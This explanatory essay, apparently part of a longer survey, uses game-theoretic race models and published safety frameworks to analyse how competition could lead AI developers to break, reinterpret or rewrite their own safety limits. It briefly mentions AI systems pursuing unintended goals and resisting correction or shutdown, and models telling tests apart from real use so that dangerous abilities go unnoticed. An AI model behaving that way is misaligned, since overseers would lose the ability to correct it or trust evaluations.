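# How competition and greed could lead AI developers past their own safety limits and into catastrophe

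## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have set limits on their own work by naming abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release, or even to keep training, until certain safeguards exist. A safety line is a limit that a developer or group of developers has said it will not cross, or will cross only with stated safeguards in place. The lines that matter most belong to the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, because they encounter new dangers first.

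One argument about catastrophic risk holds that AI developers will cross their own safety limits. It starts from the idea of a race, in which being first is worth much more than being second and safety work slows developers down. In an early and careful version of the argument, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could push AI companies to invest less in safety than they themselves would like. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the same reasoning to the United States and China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*.

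Taken apart, the argument has five links:

1. A developer draws a safety line.
2. Stopping at the line costs the developer money or position.
3. The developer crosses the line or moves it.
4. The model that results is more dangerous than the line allowed.
5. A catastrophe follows.

Catastrophe follows only if every step in the chain occurs. A developer may have drawn its line too cautiously, in which case crossing it does no harm, and a dangerous model may still cause no disaster because somebody catches the problem in time. But the argument does not require every developer to fail, or any developer to fail often. As an illustration, if developers come up to a line ten times, with an independent 5% chance of disaster each time, the chance of at least one disaster is about 40%. Rendall and colleagues add that developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine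 the outcome for everyone.

The argument concerns three kinds of catastrophe. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody meant to give them and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Even without being hostile, the systems could do the damage as a by-product of pursuing those goals, for instance by taking resources that people need. The second is a biological or cyber attack, in which a model gives a person or group the skill to make a dangerous pathogen or cripple critical infrastructure. The third is war between states. States might hand nuclear decisions to machines, misjudge each other's strength, or strike first for fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. War fits the argument's causal chain less well than the other two, because the race itself could cause it without any developer exceeding its own safety limits.

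### Where developers write their lines down

Most safety lines are set in a safety framework, a published document in which a developer says where its lines are and what it will do on reaching them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among those without one in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which also urged Mistral, the leading European developer, to publish a full framework. The argument begins with a developer setting safety lines, so as stated it does not apply to a company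 that has set none. Such a company can still be the rival to which other developers would lose ground if they stopped.

Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model that trigger a duty for the developer. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, since replaced, set one such threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to put a defined standard of safeguards in place. If it couldn't do so immediately, it had to use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If that also wasn't possible, it had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security against theft, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). OpenAI's framework had two tiers, "High" and "Critical".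 A model at "High" needed safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" also needed them during development, and OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Safety frameworks differ a good deal in how strictly they constrain developers. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks it reviewed, but none in those of Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI. The person who decides whether a safety limit applies usually works for the company. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on release and may accept whatever risk remains.

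AI developers came closest to agreeing on a common limit at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. According to the full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It would continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk stayed below those thresholds, and would not develop or deploy the model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below them.

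That is a strong promise, and nothing in it releases a signatory if a rival goes ahead, but it is voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether it has reached them. Signatories may also let their approaches "evolve" if they give public reasons. At the time, 27 nations agreed only to work towards shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had agreed to the commitments but published no framework.

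### Greed, fear and failure to coordinate

People who make the argument tend to conflate three explanations for why a company might exceed safety limits it set in good faith. These explanations call for different remedies.

In this argument, greed means taking a private gain while others bear the harm, which economists call an externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the buyer. In a catastrophe, others bear a far larger share of the harm, because a company cannot lose more than it owns and any damage beyond that is not among its costs. The gains are also very large. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) puts the money at stake at $7 trillion and reports the view of industry insiders that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Greed could lead even a monopolist, with no competitors,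 to cross its own safety limits.

Fear of a rival can push a developer past its own safety limits, even if it would gladly wait, because it expects someone less careful or someone hostile to get there first. Askell and colleagues argue that a company might even release a system it considers worse than no system at all if it thinks the rival's would be even worse. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning about states, whose officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. Fear can have this effect even when it is mistaken. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and they point out that much of the lobbying that presents it as a racer comes from the American technology industry. They also think China might start to race if enough people in Washington act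 as though it already had.

Developers may also fail to coordinate, so that none holds back even though each would prefer that all did. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem and compare it to pollution, which firms may all dislike and still produce. It differs from plain fear in what the rival wants. There is nothing to coordinate with a rival that would press on under any terms, whereas one that would stop once others stopped lacks assurance that they will.

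In practice, companies act from both greed and competitive pressure. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had caused the race themselves by stalling regulation that would have bound them all. If Tegmark is right, greed helped cause the failure to coordinate, and companies that now cite competitive pressure as an excuse worked to keep that pressure in place.

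### The choice as a game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the difference between these situations exact. Suppose two developers, A and B, have each reached a safety line. Each must either hold at the line or cross it, without knowing what the other will do. Each cell in the table shows what the outcome is worth to A, then what it is worth to B, using invented numbers.

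| | B holds | B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A crosses** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by crossing and 3 by holding. If B crosses, A gets 1 by crossing and 0 by holding. A therefore does better by crossing in either case. The same is true for B, so both cross and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint. Both crossing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone.

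Changing one number turns this prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If the prize for crossing while the other holds is 2 instead of 4 for each developer, A does best to hold when B holds, since 3 is more than 2, and still does best to cross when B crosses. Restraint is then each developer's best choice if and only if it expects restraint from the other. The game now has two Nash equilibria, "both hold" and "both cross", and which one occurs depends on what the developers expect of each other.

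Askell and colleagues give a rule for how much A must trust B for holding to be the better choice. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding. If the prize is 2, holding is worth 3p to A and crossing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so holding is better when p is above one half. If the prize is 4, crossing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. That is always one more than the 3p from holding, so crossing is better however much A trusts B.

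The same calculation shows the effect of fear. If the prize stays at 2 but holding alone is a disaster, worth −3 instead of 0, A will hold only if it is more than 80% sure that B will too. Two developers who both want restraint will therefore both cross if each thinks the other is 70% likely to hold.

The table leaves out externalities. If the public loses 100 whenever anyone crosses, every number in the table stays the same, because the loss does not fall on A or B. Fines, lawsuits and departing customers matter because they shift part of the public's loss onto the developers, which can lower a payoff from 4 to 2. Askell and colleagues think this is the most likely reason that drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 specialists,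 believes that AI developers could avoid such a race with only a little coordination. The expert argues that developers share an interest in avoiding an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and could jointly own an insurer that polices them all.

The table leaves out that real developers face the same choice repeatedly, which lets them punish defectors and build trust, so Askell and colleagues consider one-off games too pessimistic. But the table also rests on the assumption that everyone can tell holding from crossing, which is often untrue in AI development. Another assumption is that being first pays. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers, and there are signs that restraint can attract customers. Axios reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused to let the Pentagon use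 its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

### Broken, evaded or rewritten

In the table a developer either holds or crosses. A line on paper can fail in more ways than that.

A developer breaks its own safety limit when it does something its written policy forbids without changing the policy. A breach is easiest to see when the limit is a number. For example, xAI's framework, as METR quoted it in 2025, allowed release only if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry in an internal test. Releasing a model that answered 1 in 10 would clearly break that limit.

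In evasion by interpretation, a company leaves the text of its safety limit unchanged but reads it so that it does not apply. Looser wording makes this easier. Under the Google DeepMind framework of the same period, the company could count its security as adequate if, for example, it matched the security applied to other models with similar capabilities. Meta's duty to stop development covered a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, but once a rival's model can enable the same scenario, Meta could argue that no later model does so uniquely. Both wordings rest on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, including the risk from rivals' models. A careful developer can defend this measure, but it also loosens each company's limit as the others advance.

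A developer can also rewrite a safety line instead of breaking it. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. The count alone is weak evidence of a problem, because a new version can be stricter than the old one, and a company that has learned something about the danger ought to revise its policy. A revision is suspicious when it loosens a line just as the developer reaches it, for reasons that concern the competition rather than the danger. A developer can also add a competitor clause in advance, which lets it relax a safety line if a rival has passed that line or is not bound by it. Crossing the line under those conditions would not violate the policy. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them with conditions of this sort.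 California's Senate Bill 53 may add to the temptation to rewrite, because it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which makes breaking a line riskier than changing it.

### What evidence could settle

No single kind of evidence covers every step of the argument. Formal models address the step where a developer crosses its own safety limit because it would lose too much by stopping. They can establish that certain payoffs lead to crossing the limit, and which payoff matters most, but not what the real payoffs are. Experiments put people in the same position and record what they do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for instance, participants who were behind were more likely to take the unsafe option. Simulations let researchers vary the conditions more widely, but they are further removed from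 decisions at real companies.

Other industries and arms treaties provide the only cases in which the full sequence from limit to disaster has had time to happen, or in which rivals have kept a limit for decades. These cases may not closely resemble AI development, and the record overrepresents failures because inquiries follow disasters but not limits that hold without incident.

The conduct of AI developers is the most direct evidence of whether safety limits exist, what companies lose by stopping at them, and whether companies stop. It is weaker evidence of why companies act as they do. A company that loosens a limit a month after a rival's launch may have yielded to pressure or may have changed its mind about the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that competition does not always reduce safety and that its effects need to be shown in each setting. What insiders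 say about their motives can help distinguish greed from fear, but their accounts need caution because fear of a reckless rival is much more flattering to admit than greed.

Testing is meant to show whether the resulting model is more dangerous, but it has become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. There is no direct evidence for the final link because no AI catastrophe of the kinds described above has happened. The available evidence comes from AI incidents that stopped short of catastrophe and from disasters with other technologies. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data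 may let the harm happen first.

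## Models of how racing lowers safety

The two developers in the table could only keep to a safety limit or break it. A real company can also gradually take less care than it promised, so most formal models of a race treat safety as a matter of degree. Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

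In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, which runs from 0 (a rival's success is as good for the team as its own) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

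The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At µ = 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains ground equal to the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. At µ = 10, it gains a tenth of that gap.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the truth in 2013, when AI groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams are then in the same position, choose the same s and win with probability 1/n. Now let one of them lower its safety by a small amount ε:

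- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se, so the gain is ε × se/µ.
- If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting while the gain is larger than the loss. They stop where se/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if µ is at least en. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. With e = 1 and µ = 1, two teams settle at s = 0.5 and run a 50% risk, while five teams settle at 0.2 and run an 80% risk. Because e and n multiply each other, hostility does as much damage as numbers. If the two teams were half as hostile, with e = 0.5, they would choose complete safety.

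In this model, a safety limit would be a promised minimum for s. Suppose the two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 have both promised 0.8. A team that cuts s to 0.79 gains about 0.008 from its better chance of winning and loses about 0.005 from the extra danger, so it makes the cut. The same reasoning applies to each further small cut until both teams reach 0.5. By then each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.40 to 0.25. Armstrong and colleagues call this process a ratchet. If real companies behave this way, they will weaken their limits in small steps that are each easy to defend, and an observer waiting for one flagrant breach may never see it.

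### What developers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these disaster risks at e = 1:

| Teams | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
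| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes things worse because teams can see when cutting corners will help them win. A team that knows its own capability, c, sets its safety at c/(en − e + 1), so safety rises with capability up to a maximum of 1. For two fully hostile teams (n = 2, e = 1), the formula gives c/2. If µ = 2, the winner's capability then averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of catastrophe is 33%.

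When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses its safety level based on how far ahead it is. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability and s its safety level. To overtake, the second team must set its own safety at least Δ lower than the leader's, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two values are equal at s = Δ/e, and if the leader chooses a higher safety level than that, the second team does better by overtaking. A fully hostile pair (e = 1) separated by 0.3 therefore ends with a winner that is 30% safe. For such a pair at µ = 2, the gap is smaller than 1 in three races out of four, so the leader usually takes less than full precautions.

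Making every team's capability public is sometimes safer than each team knowing only its own. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% when everything is public and 56% when each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal (µ = 10, with e = 1), the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because the best of five is less likely to be a weak team that took chances. In the other two information cases, an extra team never lowers the risk.

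All of this assumes that the highest score always wins. Research also involves luck, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds to the model. In its two-state version, a lead improves the odds of winning by an amount that depends on m, the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 88% of the time at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

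Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves the odds of winning. They also find that the harm from publicity depends on decisiveness, m. In the example they plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6, the point at which a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. Below that, publicity mainly shows some states that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile. They expect m to be high when a technology iterates on an existing one. That fits AI models that improve on their predecessors by familiar methods better than a search for an unknown breakthrough.

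In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, according to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues support their model with history. In October 1957 the United States learned from Sputnik that a rival it had underrated was slightly ahead. The American government had given its satellite little priority, but launched one four months later. In the missile race of the same years, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of rockets coming off the line "like sausages" but kept the real numbers secret. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and the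 cases are better evidence of haste than of lower safety.

These models don't justify secrecy about safety, because the information they deal with is how capable each team is. In the coordination game of the previous section, restraint requires trust, which depends on knowing whether the other side is keeping its word. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make that trust harder to build. Rivals may therefore do better to learn more about each other's precautions and less about each other's progress. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a report on a model's dangerous abilities also reveals how capable the model is.

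### Racing for a prize with negative value

In a more recent model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), AI developers are firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Each firm is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Speed raises a firm's chance of getting there first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom.

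Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for the winner. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, that a firm that drops out still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes one, so it may as well try to win. To use invented numbers, suppose success is worth 5 to the winner, doom is worth −10 to every firm, and AGI has a 40% chance of bringing doom whoever builds it. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10, or −1, while watching a rival win is worth −0.4 × 10, or −4. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, which is worth 0, but every firm still prefers winning to losing.

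This result does not depend on the fear of a worse rival described in the previous section, because the rival here is exactly as careful as the firm itself. The result also suggests that executives who warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology that could cause it could be sincere in both the warning and the investment.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI safer depends on the same critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources make AGI safer because each firm can spend on both speed and safety. Above it, they make AGI more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few competitors. It is hard to say which side of the critical number today's industry is on, because the number depends on the value of winning and the chance of doom, and developers disagree widely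 about both.

The most useful result for safety limits comes from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too, because they have less need to hurry, and all of the firms can end up better off.

The older model shows why this could work and how it could fail. Suppose one of the two fully hostile teams at µ = 1, which settled at a safety level of 0.5, is instead bound to 0.8. The other team's best reply is now about 0.69, and the risk of disaster drops from 50% to about 27%. The bound team wins less often, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.31. Once the rival has moved to 0.69, however, the first team would do even better by cutting its own safety to about 0.61. If it is free to do that, the rival will expect it, and both teams will start to slide back towards 0.5. On this reasoning, a strict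 safety limit gives competitors little reason to slow down if the developer that set it can rewrite it at will, but a binding limit could protect everyone, including that developer.

### Short races and long ones

In the models above, each team chooses its level of safety once, and then the race ends. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into rounds. Developers earn a small benefit in each round and a large prize at the end. Safety precautions reduce a developer's payoff and limit its speed to 1. A developer that skips them avoids that loss and moves at a higher speed, v, but with probability q it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. It may also be caught in any round and earn nothing for that round.

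Instead of assuming perfectly rational players, Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which a population of players tends to copy whichever strategy is earning most. In a short race only the final prize matters much, and the payoffs, which Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, set out in full, become simple. Count as 1 what each of two safe developers earns per round from sharing the prize. At v = 1.5 and q = 0.6, a developer earns:

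| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 2. It gets the prize 1.5 times as fast and keeps it with probability 0.4, so its payoff is 1.2. Two unsafe developers share the prize and earn 0.6 each.

A safe pair earns more than an unsafe pair when 1 > v(1 − q), or q > 1 − 1/v. But for safety to spread through an evenly mixed population, a safe developer's two payoffs must add up to more than an unsafe developer's, which requires 1 > 3v(1 − q), or q > 1 − 1/(3v). At v = 1.5, these thresholds for q are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would all do better by being safe but drift into being unsafe. Above 78%, the danger is so great that developers behave safely without any rules.

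In the upper part of the dilemma zone, where q is between 67% and 78%, the payoff for being unsafe against a safe rival is below 1. This makes the game a coordination game, in which two safe developers have no reason to change. Unsafe play still spreads because a safe developer does so badly against an unsafe rival.

Han and colleagues find that when the risk is below 33%, in the "innovation zone", unsafe development is best for welfare and regulation would do harm. They measure welfare as the racers' average payoff. The result holds when racers share one another's setbacks, but it doesn't cover a catastrophe that falls mainly on people outside the race, whose losses the measure leaves out. Racers may reasonably accept a 30% risk of losing their own investment for the sake of speed, but it doesn't follow that the public should accept a 30% risk of disaster.

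In long races, by contrast, the final prize is remote, so developers care about what they earn each round. Unsafe play becomes rare if the chance of either a setback or detection is high enough, and where the risk is low, developers may even be more cautious than is good for them. Han and colleagues also include reciprocal players, who start safe and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race, such a player does no better than one who is always safe, because it loses ground in the first round and never makes it up. In a long race, it holds out against unsafe rivals better than an always-safe player does, provided that detection is unlikely. A later experiment put people into a race based on this model.

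Cimpeanu and colleagues then changed who competes with whom. The dilemma remains when every player has the same number of rivals, but unsafe play falls across almost the whole range of conditions when a few players have many more connections than the rest. This suggests that a regulator could achieve a lot by influencing a handful of well-connected firms. However, the simulated populations had between 100 and 1,024 players. There are far fewer frontier developers, and most of them compete directly with one another.

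### Where the assumptions are weakest

These models generally assume that whoever is first wins all or most of the prize. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI development has a finish line. It may be a perpetual race in which companies try to stay ahead. Followers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a similar argument about states: Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones, and would probably follow closely even if an American company built superintelligence first.

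Askell and colleagues point out that a perpetual race still rewards speed when the gap between rivals is small, so some pressure on safety remains. But such a race involves repeated sales, a reputation to lose and time for rivals to respond to each other, which makes it look more like Han and colleagues' long race than their short one. Much therefore depends on whether developers believe a single decisive system is close. If a developer doesn't believe this and sells a better product every few months, it is in a long race.

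The models also assume that making AI safer always slows development. Askell and colleagues need to assume only that money spent on safety adds less to speed than the same money spent elsewhere, and they see reasons for a company to spend it on safety anyway. Besides the fines, lawsuits and departing customers already described, an accident damages a company's reputation and can bring burdensome regulation. The people in companies also care what their products do. Askell and colleagues treat firms as pure profit-seekers only as a worst case, and they warn that treating firms this way can help make them behave that way.

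Armstrong and colleagues leave such rewards out, but adding them takes one step. Suppose each unit of safety earns a team an extra r whether or not it wins the race. Cutting safety by ε now costs an additional εr, and safety settles at

s = (µ/e)(1/n + r)

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, an r of 0.2 lowers the risk from 50% to 30%, and an r of 0.5 removes it. With five teams, removing the risk would take an r of 0.8, so outsiders must apply more pressure when more teams are racing.

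The size of r depends on the kind of harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many types of accident, fierce competition should itself lead companies to spend a good deal on safety, partly because a safer product is often a better one. A model that ignores its instructions, for example, is hard to sell. But the paper also argues that companies neglect research on catastrophic risks, and it cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous abilities.

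Askell and colleagues explain why the usual incentives for safety are weakest for catastrophic risks. Customers can't inspect a complex model any more than airline passengers can inspect flight software, and waiting to see which products fail doesn't help if the first failure is irreversible. The developer may also be overconfident because its own measurements of safety are poor. Liability works only if the company and the courts can still settle the claim after the accident, and if AI advances by sudden leaps, both courts and customers may react too late. Reputation and liability are therefore good reasons to expect a company to handle everyday faults carefully, but they give little reason to expect it to stop at a limit that guards against catastrophe.

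Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead treat overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. With two fully hostile states (µ = 1), no information and no luck, their formula gives a 50% risk of disaster when only the winner counts and 75% when both count equally. A state that takes precautions still gives up just as much speed but now controls only half of the result, so it takes fewer. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for developers who choose between racing and pausing. It finds that pausing is the best choice in more cases if a loser's AI can also bring doom. The difference depends on whether fear of a shared disaster restrains the racers.

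### Talk of a race

The payoffs in all these models are the ones the players believe they face, so the way people talk about AI development can change them. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of an actual race from those of describing AI development as a race. They worry about a greater risk of conflict and about corner-cutting on safety and governance, and they look for other ways to describe the work that would encourage collaboration.

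In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, hostile language raises e, and with two teams and µ = 1, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increased the risk from zero to 50%. In Han and colleagues' terms, a claim that one decisive prize is within reach can persuade developers to treat a long race as a short one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, given the danger, a more modest estimate of the prize, and the fact that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

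Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI. It says the race narrative is now undermining international cooperation. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, calls the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy". These are informed judgements, but nobody has measured how much calling AI development a race makes developers work faster or less carefully, and a real contest would also lead people to talk about a race.

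AI Impacts, a research group, notes that people may be racing even when their incentives don't amount to a race. A developer may say it must move fast, at great risk to others, because its rivals will never stop. That argument depends on the incentives actually amounting to a race. If they don't, the developer can't use it to excuse the risk or to justify not trying to coordinate.

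## Models of whether a shared catastrophe restrains rivals

Some formal models predict that rival AI developers become more careful as a possible shared catastrophe grows, and others contradict this, mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens to a developer that holds back. More care seems natural because some AI catastrophes would ruin the developer too, which gives it a self-interested reason for caution that a disaster harming only the public would not. A company that lost control of a powerful system could lose its business, and its owners and staff could lose their lives.

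### A cost that cancels out

A shared disaster does not deter at all, however large it is, according to Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players are close to deploying AGI, which is worth V if it works. Deploying costs I. The AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise a disaster costs each player D, whoever caused it. The player that deploys second gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are:

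- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- following: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. Take invented numbers, with V = 20, I = 8, π = 0.8 and nothing for the follower (S = 0):

| | Disaster costs each player 100 | Disaster costs each player 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploys first** | −12 | −192 |
| **Waits while the rival deploys** | −20 | −200 |

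Moving first is better by 8 in both columns. In general, a player prefers to move first once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), which is 10 here and does not depend on D. Deploying is worth more than nothing only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which is 35 if D is 100 and 260 if D is 1,000. A larger disaster raises only the second threshold, which widens the range between the two. Tan calls this range the "suicide region" because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by it, as the firms do in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

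Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that does not strike first survives as long as its rival doesn't strike either, so the payoff from waiting is about zero. The expected damage from war then lowers only the payoff from striking, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

Fear of a less careful rival gives a player another reason to deploy first. Suppose a player believes its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. Moving first then lowers the chance of disaster from 30% to 20%, which is worth 10 if D is 100. This exceeds the cost of deploying, so the player would release even a system with no commercial value. Both players can believe this about each other, and they then deploy sooner if they fear a larger disaster.

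Tan concludes that a limited AI accident would do little to slow a race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. This is true if players only come to think a disaster would be worse. If they also learned from it that their systems were less safe than they had believed, they would wait longer, because halving π from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the threshold for moving first from 10 to 20.

### Liability and prize sharing

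Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. Private liability puts a cost on the deployer alone, so the cost no longer cancels out. In the example with D = 100, an extra liability of 100 raises the threshold for moving first from 10 to 35, where deployment covers the deployer's own expected losses. A liability of 2D, or 200, raises it to 60, where the two players' combined payoff turns positive. Tan recommends this "double liability", but it counts only the two players' losses, and the right figure would be far higher if the disaster also harmed billions of other people.

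Tan would require developers to post capital in advance, because nobody could collect the money after a true catastrophe. A developer would forfeit the capital for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm followed. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller sums would still raise the threshold and would be better suited to severe but survivable accidents.

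Prize sharing reduces the advantage of being first, and removes it if the follower gets half the value. In the example, a share of 42% has the same effect as double liability, and if D is 1,000 the share has to be 49%. Tan would secure the sharing with a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share exceptional profits. In this model the money has to go to the rival. If the winner gave half its gains to charity instead, the threshold would rise only from 10 to 20. Prize sharing is also hard to apply to the race Tan describes, because the winner gains dominance over the loser and could refuse to pay.

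In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) objects that both remedies need an authority able to enforce them, and no such authority exists above states. The objection is weaker for companies in one country, whose government could impose either remedy. Kapelko proposes instead a voluntary broker that arranges deals between AI companies, such as sharing computing power, and spends its fees on safety research. Kapelko's analysis shows that this fails if too much of that research also makes AI more capable.

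### When waiting can mean that nobody deploys

Tan compares deploying first with waiting while the rival deploys. Neither player considers what happens if both wait. Suppose that outcome is worth 0 to each, and that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. With V = 20 and D = 100, the game is:

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −20, −12 |
| **A deploys** | −12, −20 | −16, −16 |

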